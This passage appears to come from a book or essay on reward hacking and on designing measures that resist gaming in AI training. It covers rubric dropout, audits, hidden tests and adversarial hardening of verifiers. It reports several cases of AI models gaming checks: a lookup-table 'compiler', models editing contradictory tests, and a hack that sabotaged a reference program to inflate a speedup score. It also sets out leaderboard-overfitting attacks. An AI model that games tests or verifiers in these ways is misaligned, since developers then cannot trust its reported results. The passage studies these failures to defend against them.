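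Suppose one of sixteen attempts is a hack and the other fifteen are equally good. Measure A scores the hack 1 point above the others, and measure B scores it 0.1 below them. Averaging the measures puts the hack 0.45 points ahead, which normalization turns into 3.9 standard deviations above the group mean. If training instead picks one measure at random for the whole group, the hack gets +3.9 under A and −3.9 under B, which cancel out on average. Random choice works like a vote in which each measure counts equally, however strongly it favors or disfavors the hack. This helps when at least half the measures rank the hack below honest work. But a designer can get the same effect with less noise by normalizing each measure separately and averaging the results.

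Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested random choice directly in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with a cheap AI judge scoring the answers against rubrics. At each training step, they randomly left out about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria. The judge used the same criteria for all sixteen attempts at a question so that their scores were comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the models' answers to a different set of questions, and these scores never affected training.

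With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the largest model on science questions peaked near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46 percent at step 600. The score fell 18.0 points with 30 percent of the criteria left out and 16.4 points with 50 percent left out, ending near 53 percent in both cases. The benefit on medical questions was smaller. The average score over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2 percent with the full rubric and 30.1 percent with half the criteria left out. Rewards on the training questions stayed about the same when criteria were left out, so the method did not work simply by slowing training.

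These results fit the theory fairly well, since random choice reduced the decline but most of it remained. Yang and colleagues prove that, before dividing by the standard deviation, leaving out criteria only rescales the expected push on the policy. They suggest, though only as an intuition, that the added noise helps because it most affects answers that owe their lead to a single criterion. Normalization may also help by limiting how much any one criterion can dominate.

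They also found that randomly dropping similar criteria as a group raised the stronger judge's scores more than dropping each one independently at the same overall rate. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and training drops each independently with a 50 percent chance, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the reward for tidiness half the time.

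### Random audits in training

Random audits transfer better than random choice because they let the designer use a check that is impractical to run on every attempt. In the earlier example, a hack earns 10 points if missed and loses 90 if caught. With a 10 percent audit rate, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Auditing every attempt and canceling the 10 points would also make the expected reward zero, but would take ten times as many checks.

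Auditing a random sample can cost much less than checking every attempt. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only for periodic evaluation. Auditing 5 percent of attempts with it would cost about as much as running the cheaper judge on all of them. At that audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 19 times the gain from hacking to deter it. The better check and the large penalty provide the protection, and auditing at random only lowers the cost.

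Normalization can undo this. Suppose again that one of sixteen attempts is a hack, and that the honest attempts all earn 0. The hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above the average if the audit misses it and 3.9 below if the audit catches it, whether the penalty is 90 points or 9,000. If audits catch a fraction *p* of such hacks, the expected push towards the hack is 3.9 × (1 − 2*p*), which falls to zero only when *p* reaches one half. A designer who relied on the usual formula and audited 10 percent of attempts would still be rewarding the hack on average.

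The designer can fix this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty affects training again. The 10 percent threshold then applies, though rare and severe penalties make each training step noisier. Audits also need a low false positive rate. If the auditor wrongly penalizes one success in a group of sixteen honest ones, training pushes the policy strongly away from good work.

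With that correction, the audit arithmetic suits policies better than organizations in some ways. A policy can't go bankrupt or dispute the penalty, and the designer knows the exact audit rate. But the penalty has no effect until audits catch some hacks, which may take a while. If 1 percent of attempts are hacks and the audit rate is 10 percent, only one attempt in 1,000 receives the penalty.

### Replacing measures during training

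Rotating randomly among old measures leaves their average unchanged, but adding a new measure with different errors changes the average, so a hack that worked before may stop earning reward. Several experiments have tested this by updating the reward during training.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 10,000 mathematics problems, using a reward model that compared each solution with the correct answer. In one version the reward model stayed fixed. In the other, they updated it at every training step to widen the gap between its scores for a good and a bad solution to each problem. The good solution was one of the policy's attempts that a rule-based checker had accepted. The bad one was a copy that another model had rewritten to reach a wrong answer. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

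| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on one test set collapsed around step 120, while its reward rose to nearly the maximum. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updates made the reward model much harder to exploit but not noticeably better at judging ordinary solutions, since its accuracy on a standard test stayed near 89.7 percent.

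The method improved on the rule-based checker by only about half a percentage point, and the checker also supplied the reliable information for the updates. In a separate test, 96 percent of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, though it accepted only 63 percent of all correct solutions. Where such a checker exists, using it directly as the reward works almost as well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to tasks without a clear correct answer.

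For such tasks, developers can collect new human judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy against it. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges, so they could measure the true reward exactly. The policy had only 410 million parameters, but they repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

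Each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point scored below zero on the true reward, but after four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each round remained above zero. However, most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

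They found that training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. A designer should therefore add new tests to the old ones instead of replacing them. This is a reason not to copy a published rotation in which half the measures drop out each year. They also found that restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the latest policy, a policy that had learned to exploit an earlier reward model often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved.

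*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updated the rubrics themselves by training a rubric writer alongside the policy. At every step, the writer produced several rubrics for each question, and the policy's reward was its average score across them. The writer earned reward for criteria that distinguished between the policy's answers, differed from one another, agreed with an existing rubric and helped the policy improve its answers. Ding and colleagues report that this beat both fixed rubrics and earlier methods of updating them.

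The rubric writer is also optimized against proxies. One of its rewards rises when its criteria produce a wider spread of scores, whether or not the spread reflects quality, and only its other rewards discourage irrelevant criteria. The same AI judge graded the answers in both training and the final evaluation, so any flaws in it could have inflated the results. Using a judge from another company, as Yang and colleagues did, would have been a better test.

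Designers also need to decide when to update a measure. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, update the rubric when rewards remain saturated, meaning that the rubric no longer distinguishes between answers. They pause the policy's training and train the rubric writer until it stops improving. This avoids unnecessary updates, but saturation can be a late warning. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score began to fall from 31.2 percent around step 240, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72 percent. A drop in a trusted score that training doesn't use would be a better signal to update. That score has to come from a fixed test, because rewards before and after an update aren't comparable, just as the federal averages for 2023 and 2024 aren't.

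New criteria also need new information, because rubrics that a model writes from memory can contain only information that model already has. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training AI research agents, therefore starts from rubrics based on searches and revises them during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria while preserving the original rubric's intended requirements, which should reduce the risk that the measure drifts from the goal.

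All these methods react to what the policy has already done, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out for rubrics updated during training. Training may reward a hack many times before the measure is corrected, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the correction may not remove the hack.

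## Keeping some measures hidden

Yang and colleagues detected that their models were getting worse by continuing to grade the answers with a second judge whose scores never affected training. Organizations get a similar benefit from measures that the people being measured don't know about. Secrecy alone helps much less in training, because a policy can learn a measure from the reward even if nobody has described it, so the measure also has to stay out of the reward.

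### Unannounced attacks on banks

To find out how its security staff perform on an ordinary day, a bank has to hire attackers and tell almost nobody, because a test announced in advance only shows how staff perform when they expect an attack. The European Central Bank published a common framework for such exercises, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms that has applied since January 2025, requires similar tests at firms that regulators select, normally at least every three years.

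A small control team inside the bank knows about the exercise, as do the supervising authority, the hired attackers and the specialists who research which real attackers the bank should worry about. The staff who defend the bank's systems don't know. The attackers work on the live systems for at least twelve weeks, towards agreed objectives such as gaining control of a payment system. The control team can stop them if they endanger the bank's operations and help them if they get stuck.

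The exercise has no pass mark. The attackers record how far they got and by what route, and the bank's records show when the defenders noticed something and how they responded. After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders about the test. The defenders then write their own account and replay the attack with the attackers. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority confirms that the test followed the rules. The detailed findings normally stay confidential because they would help real attackers.

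Such an exercise gives good evidence about particular weaknesses but poor evidence about whether one bank is safer than another, because each bank is tested only once every few years and faces different attackers.

### When secrecy works and why it fades

Manheim argues that a secret measure can prevent gaming if participants understand the goal but can't easily guess the measure. Students who don't know what subject an exam covers have no reason to study for it. Secrecy is most useful when the designer has found weaknesses in the measure that are hard to remove. It also works when the aim is only to measure, especially if participants never need to see their results.

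A measure that gives frequent feedback is hard to keep secret, because people gradually work out what counts with each reward they receive. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then changing it, as teachers do when they write new exam questions each year. The bank exercises fit this advice well. Staff know they are supposed to detect intruders, but they get no weekly score that would reveal what counts, and the next exercise can use different attacks.

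Manheim also warns that secrecy creates a new way to cheat when the people who administer a measure are judged by its results. A control team that wanted a flattering outcome could quietly warn the defenders. Supervision by the authority makes this harder but can't rule it out.

Secrecy also reduces fairness and trust. Academics who don't know which measures will decide their tenure have less opportunity to game them, but they also can't tell what their employer expects or whether it applied the same standard to everyone. Choosing the measure after the work is done raises the same objection. Manheim suggests explaining the procedure beforehand, limiting the later choice to dropping or reweighting items on a fixed list, and leaving that choice to an uninvolved third party. In some settings the law requires transparency, which may rule out a secret measure.

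### The case against relying on secrecy

Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defense. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the system, and Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to the debate over openness in AI development. They accept that hiding a design can help, since attackers must first work out how it operates. But they consider it risky as the main protection, because an attacker may still find a hidden flaw, and secrecy keeps out the people who might have reported it.

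Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI systems, not metrics, but their argument also applies to metrics if we separate a measure's design from its contents. A cipher that meets Kerckhoffs's standard still has a secret key, which its users can replace if it leaks. Exam questions are like the key, and the rules for writing and marking them are like the cipher. A designer can publish the rules and hide this year's questions. Hiding the rules only delays the failure of a measure that would fail as soon as someone read them, such as a judge that rewards sheer length.

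Hidden questions can also contain mistakes that outsiders cannot catch. This is a serious problem in programming, where tests may reject valid solutions, as OpenAI found when it reviewed SWE-bench. A developer can reduce the problem by letting an outside auditor inspect the hidden tests and by publishing them after retiring them.

### How the reward reveals a measure

A policy in training receives the kind of frequent feedback that Manheim warns about. The assistant that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, for example, learned from its rewards to write about half of its answers as lists.

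In training, a hidden measure therefore has to be a held-out measure, like the exact check in Countdown-Code and the panel of stronger models in the rubric experiments. Some information about it still leaks into training because developers act on the scores. They may keep the version of the model that scored best, stop a run when the score falls, or change the reward and start again.

This leak is small compared with what using the hidden test as a reward can reveal. Picking one of sixteen saved versions of a model conveys at most 4 bits of information about the test, because 2⁴ = 16, and ten such choices convey at most 40 bits. If the same test supplied a pass-or-fail reward for each of the 59,000 attempts in one of Deng and colleagues' small runs, training could receive up to 59,000 bits.

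### How test data wear out

Statisticians have worked out how much repeated use can distort a test. Suppose a hidden test has *n* examples, and each use returns one model's average score, between 0 and 1. The error is the difference between this average and the average the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar examples.

If the developer chooses all *k* models before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one average is off by more than *ε* is at most

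2*k* × e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 looks, all the averages are within 0.023 of their true values with 95 percent probability. For a single look, the margin would be 0.014, so the other 999 looks add only about 0.009.

This formula no longer applies once the choice of model depends on earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with an attack on a machine-learning competition's public leaderboard. Suppose a competitor must predict 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them.

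1. The competitor submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each.
2. About half of the lists score above 50 percent by luck, and the competitor keeps those.
3. The competitor submits a final list that gives, for each label, the answer most common among the kept lists.

Each kept list is right about 0.4 percentage points more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a final list that scores about 57 percent on the hidden labels but only 50 percent on new ones. Starting with 10,000 random lists would raise the score on the hidden labels to about 71 percent. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can cause much of the overfitting.

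Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables. The data were random, so no predictor could truly exceed 50 percent accuracy. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the answer in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The combined predictor appeared more than 63 percent accurate on the test set.

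Feldman and Steinke (2017) explain in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* that, in the worst case, the error after *k* looks at a test of *n* examples grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Reusing the whole test then gives no better guarantee than splitting it into *k* parts and using a new part for each look. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 looks, each part would have only ten examples.

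### Ways to make a test last longer

The remedies limit how much each evaluation reveals. The simplest adds random noise to every score. With Feldman and Steinke's settings, a pass rate near 50 percent would receive noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. This barely affects comparisons between clearly different models, but it hides most of the tiny differences that the voting attack relies on.

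Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the reported score can improve only about twenty times, however many models the developer submits. The developer learns how good the best model is, but not how the others compare. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) showed that a randomized version reduces the error from order 1/*n*^(1/3) to order 1/*n*^0.4, where *n* is the number of examples in the hidden test set.

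Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method that compares a model's average on the training examples with its average on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training average. If they differ, the developer sees the hidden average with noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. A developer can therefore check models a very large number of times, as long as few of the checks reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent result, and the averages it reported were off by at most about 4 percentage points.

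The table compares the possible errors for 10,000 examples and 1,000 looks. The usual formulas omit constant factors, so the last column gives figures that include them.

| How the developer uses the test | Formula without constants | Value of the formula | Error with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All looks fixed in advance | √(ln *k* / *n*) | 0.03 | At most 0.023, with 95% probability |
| Looks depend on earlier exact scores | √(*k* / *n*) | 0.32 | About 0.07 under the voting attack |
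| Looks depend on earlier scores with noise | √(√(*k* ln *k*) / *n*) | 0.09 | At most 0.22 on average |
| Looks depend on earlier Ladder scores | (ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3) | 0.12 | At most 0.16, with 95% probability |

The 0.07 is the damage from one simple attack, and a better attack could do more. The other figures in that column are guaranteed limits on the damage from any possible strategy. At 1,000 looks, the limits for noise and the Ladder are too loose to be reassuring. The Ladder's limit grows slowly, though, and a million looks would raise it only from 0.16 to 0.19. The limit for noise would rise above 1, which guarantees nothing, and a million exact scores would let the voting attack reach almost 100 percent.

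People seldom overfit this badly in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is partly because people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already using the Ladder. A program that searches through thousands of exact scores would not have this protection.

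The theory also leaves out bias in the measure itself, which matters a great deal in reward design. It compares a score on 10,000 examples with a score on unlimited examples, both from the same measure. If the hidden judge overrates long answers, the score on unlimited examples is wrong too. A developer who repeatedly keeps the version this judge prefers will gradually select for longer answers, even if the test contains millions of questions. In M = G + E, more examples give a more precise value of M but do not remove a bias in E.

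### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. A search program repeatedly prompted an agent for new versions, guided by the visible score, without any training.

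Most agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs had a larger gap, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length. Code length explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

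In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers and passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it had a higher visible score. A developer who compared the two versions on the hidden tests would have chosen the real compiler, and this choice would have revealed only one bit of information about those tests.

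Zhao and colleagues treat every gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Tests that combine features are harder than tests of single features, so an honest but mediocre programmer would also do worse on them. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more failures came from features that worked alone but not together. The gap is still a useful warning, because the program doesn't work properly in either case. To separate gaming from weak programming, a developer could add hidden tests of single features. A program written honestly should pass these about as often as the visible ones, while a lookup table would fail both kinds of hidden test.

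*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured gaming more directly. It altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions and told models to prioritize the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. On one set of tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the time when it could see and edit the tests.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, though they could still write special cases to match the tests' expected outputs. When models could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, but their cheating rate on the contradictory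 ones also rose, from 33 to 38 percent.

Visible tests help a programmer understand what the user wants, so showing some tests and hiding others is better than hiding them all. Showing more tests of the hidden kind has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

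Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming problems. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, scored with extra tests of the same kind, the two copies ended only 0.2 points apart. The result makes it unlikely that training on the original tests lowered the score by more than 0.75 points.

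The held-out score was useful here because it showed that the inflated reward had done no measurable harm. A developer who looked only at the incorrect programs that earned reward might have expected much more harm. The result held in two other model families, but all the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and trained for only 400 steps. More capable models, or models trained for longer, might exploit the weak tests more.

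### An alarm rather than a reward

Manheim points out that employees who know a secret measure exists may pursue the goals they think it is most likely to cover. A held-out measure can't motivate a policy in this way, because training responds only to the reward. It still works very well for detecting failure in training, but if the designer adds it to the reward, the policy can start learning to exploit its flaws.

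The same applies to programs that detect cheating, since a policy may learn to evade a detector that affects its reward. Detectors can still help in a more limited role, such as selecting solutions for further training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detector that examines how training on a solution would change the model's weights. This reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. For mathematics and code, the paper also checked the detector against a separate test, which replaced a hint in the question with a wrong one and recorded whether the model still answered correctly. A developer who uses a detector to select solutions needs a separate check like this, because the detector is no longer held out.

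A held-out measure reveals least when it is used only to raise an alarm. Suppose a program compares each new version's score on 10,000 hidden examples with its training score and reports only whether the gap exceeds an agreed limit. Dwork and colleagues' analysis of yes-or-no answers implies that a developer could run 1,000 such checks, with up to five alarms, and all the hidden averages would almost certainly stay within 5 percentage points of their true values. Five or fewer alarms can fall among 1,000 checks in about 8 trillion ways, but the chance of a 5-point error on any one check fixed in advance is about 4 in 10²². The total risk, across all those patterns and all 1,000 checks, is therefore only a few in a million.

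Developers can still make a hidden measure less reliable as an alarm if they keep adjusting the reward until the alarm stops, because they are then optimizing against the measure themselves. They should record each use of the measure, replace the hidden examples after several alarms, and keep another test that nobody consults until the model is finished. Kaggle similarly bases its final rankings on labels not used for the public leaderboard.

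## Attacking the measure before relying on it

A held-out measure detects a reward exploit only after a policy has begun to use it. Designers can find many exploits earlier by *red-teaming* a measure, which means looking for ways to score well without serving the goal. Stumborg and colleagues advise analysts to do this with potential measures before anyone depends on them. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming" and compares it to a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

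For the company that pays a bonus for patching, the procedure might go like this:

1. The company states the goal without mentioning the measure: attackers can't use known flaws to get into its computers.
2. It asks people who know the work for the cheapest ways to reach 100 percent without serving that goal. One is to record hard flaws as "handled by other means".
3. It tries them. A technician files this paperwork for ten flaws on spare machines that remain open to attack, and the company sees whether the score goes up.
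4. It repairs the measure, for instance by counting a flaw as handled only if a second team has tried to exploit it and failed.
5. It checks that honest work still counts. Disconnecting an old machine from the network really does handle a flaw, so the new rule has to allow for that.
6. It returns to step 2, because the repair has made some other trick the cheapest.

In Manheim's version, teams imagine the tricks rather than try them, and Manheim warns that teams often run such exercises poorly. Repairing a measure can also do damage. For example, a school that measures hours in the classroom discourages teachers from planning lessons or consulting colleagues. If the school responds by requiring set amounts of each activity, teachers can no longer choose what would help their own students most. The check on honest work should therefore include unusual approaches as well as typical ones.

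A company can run through these steps a few times with a handful of people. For a verifier, software can do most of the work and repeat it thousands of times.

### Feeding the verifier wrong answers

Programmers look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied this to verifiers for arithmetic problems, short programs and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). For each task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a strict one, then generated answers known to be right or wrong. A typical wrong answer mentioned the correct number and then gave a different one as its final answer.

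The faulty verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the checks one at a time to see which ones helped. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83 to 23 percent. Adding a check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false acceptances.

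The zeros are weak evidence, because Ray designed the strict verifiers to fix the same bugs that the fuzzer was built to trigger. Tests of existing software are more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, against 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test left out. Another tool, jsonschema, couldn't read any of the 80 wrong tool calls it was tested on, so it accepted none of them.

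### Auditing coding environments

In real programming tasks, it is harder to tell whether a patch that passes the tests solves the problem or exploits the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined this in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The attacker, a Claude model, saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each patch alongside the correct fix on new inputs, and counted a passing patch as a hack only if the two behaved differently on at least one input.

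Claude Sonnet 4 found hacks for 22.4 percent of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent over three runs, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One hack set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test. Some of the other patches may have been acceptable alternatives, since a program can differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report described lowers the two rates to 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

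Comparing the passing patches with the correct fix was essential. When Rajan hid that fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Counting every passing patch as a hack would have wrongly recorded those 28 as flaws in the tests.

Repairing the tests was harder than attacking them. Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the hacks, but 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then assessed whether each new test blocked its hack. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge counted seven of eight tasks as repaired when only one was.

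Rajan got much better results by keeping a test only if the correct fix passed it and the hack failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set, and for all 35 tasks that attackers had hacked in four benchmarks released in 2026. These tests block the hacks found so far, but attackers may find others. The tests may also reject some good work, because they were checked against only one of many honest solutions.

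### One agent attacks and another repairs

Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated the whole procedure with three AI agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). The *hacker* gets up to three tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, the *fixer* edits the verifier to block that exploit. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the edited verifier, and this repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have passed.

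All three agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and the team tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the loop cut the success rate of unaided attacks from 39.2 to 16.7 percent. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell only from 50 to 39 percent.

The loop also reduced honest success from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression program. The fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped hackers from faking a successful run, but it also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different formula.

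On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs that run on graphics processors, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. But to save computation, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer blocked a common way of loading code that the reference didn't use, so the final verifier rejected every honest solution from both models. After the team had the fixer relax two of its defenses, honest success returned to 98 percent for Gemini and 92 percent for Opus, while attack success stayed at zero.

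All the KernelBench tasks use the same verifier code, so the fixers shared their repairs. The defenses in the final verifier for one matrix multiplication task all came from work on 13 other tasks.

### Weak attackers preparing for strong ones

A designer has to harden a verifier with the models available now, but a policy may later become more capable than any of them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether this can work. They first isolated the verifier so that it received only the files the task was supposed to produce. They then used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, and let the attacker read the verifier's code.

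A repair had to pass three checks. A reviewer looked for changes to what the task required, a program replayed saved honest solutions, and a solver that hadn't seen the verifier attempted the task from scratch. The table gives success rates per attempt for three stronger models on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, in the original environment, after isolation, and after the full procedure.

| Stronger model | Attacks without seeing the verifier's code | Attacks after reading the code | Honest attempts |
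|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |

This loop did much less harm to honest work than the earlier one, and much of the improvement came from the three checks. When the team removed them, honest success for Opus 5 ended at 71.2 percent instead of 91.2. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but excluded a file that a new honest solution needed, and only that new attempt revealed the mistake.

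Alternating between attacks and repairs also worked better than making one repair after a large batch of attacks. The team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated verifier and then made a single repair, with checks on honest work. Opus 5 still beat these verifiers in 83.3 percent of attempts when it could read the code, compared with 63.1 percent for verifiers repaired in the loop. In one task, for example, the hacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a replacement, the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, and the fixer then moved the comparison into the tests themselves. The single repair had left the original library function in place.

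Attackers that could read the verifier's code still succeeded about half the time after hardening. On KernelBench, attacks without access to the code almost never succeeded, but attacks with access succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts. A policy in training usually can't read its verifier's code, but it gradually learns how the verifier behaves from its rewards, so its chances of a successful attack probably lie between these figures. Zeng and colleagues showed that hardening makes verifiers harder to attack, which is a good sign for training, but they did not train a policy on the hardened tasks.

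### Exploits too rare to find by sampling

Suppose that an exploit turns up once in 100,000 ordinary attempts. The chance that 10,000 test attempts all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would occur about 100 times in a training run of ten million. Because training strongly reinforces lone successes, the first few may be enough to make the exploit common.

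A developer would need about 300,000 test attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing this exploit at least once. In general, after *n* attempts without an exploit, a developer can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand clean attempts are therefore compatible with as many as 3,000 exploits in a run of ten million.

Sampling helps even less when there are many rare exploits. If there were a thousand, each with a rate of one in 100,000, together they would make up 1 percent of attempts. Ten thousand test attempts would reveal about 95 of them, and repairing all 95 would lower the total rate only from 1.0 to 0.9 percent.

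Deliberate search does better because it makes exploits more common in the sample. If asking a model to cheat raises the rate of an exploit from one in 100,000 to one in 500, 1,500 attempts are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Fixing each exploit as it appears also stops the attacker from finding it again, which pushes the search towards new ones.

Reading the verifier's code also helps a hacker direct its search for exploits. On one KernelBench task, a hacker with access to the code noticed that the score was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. It found the reference program in memory and made it do useless extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with access used this exploit twice, while none of 49 attempts without access did. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate without access could still be as high as about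 6 percent, so this comparison is weak by itself. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence by varying whether the hacker in their loop could read the code. Opus 5's later attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time when that hacker couldn't read it, compared with 12.1 percent when it could. Opus 5 made these later attacks without the code in both cases.

But an attacker tries only the attacks it thinks of, so it can miss flaws. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour attacking each of 61 scientific tasks, and the agent failed on all of them. Rajan then took correct results for 40 of the tasks and corrupted them mechanically, for instance by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the best solutions were missing.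 Mechanical corruption works well here because nobody has to see a reason to make a particular mistake.

A model in training can also find exploits that nobody anticipated. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares the assistant's actions with the correct ones, using exact matching for details such as an email's ID and a language model for free text. To test the verifier, the team altered correct sequences of actions, sometimes in ways that should change its verdict and sometimes in ways that shouldn't. They acknowledge that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".

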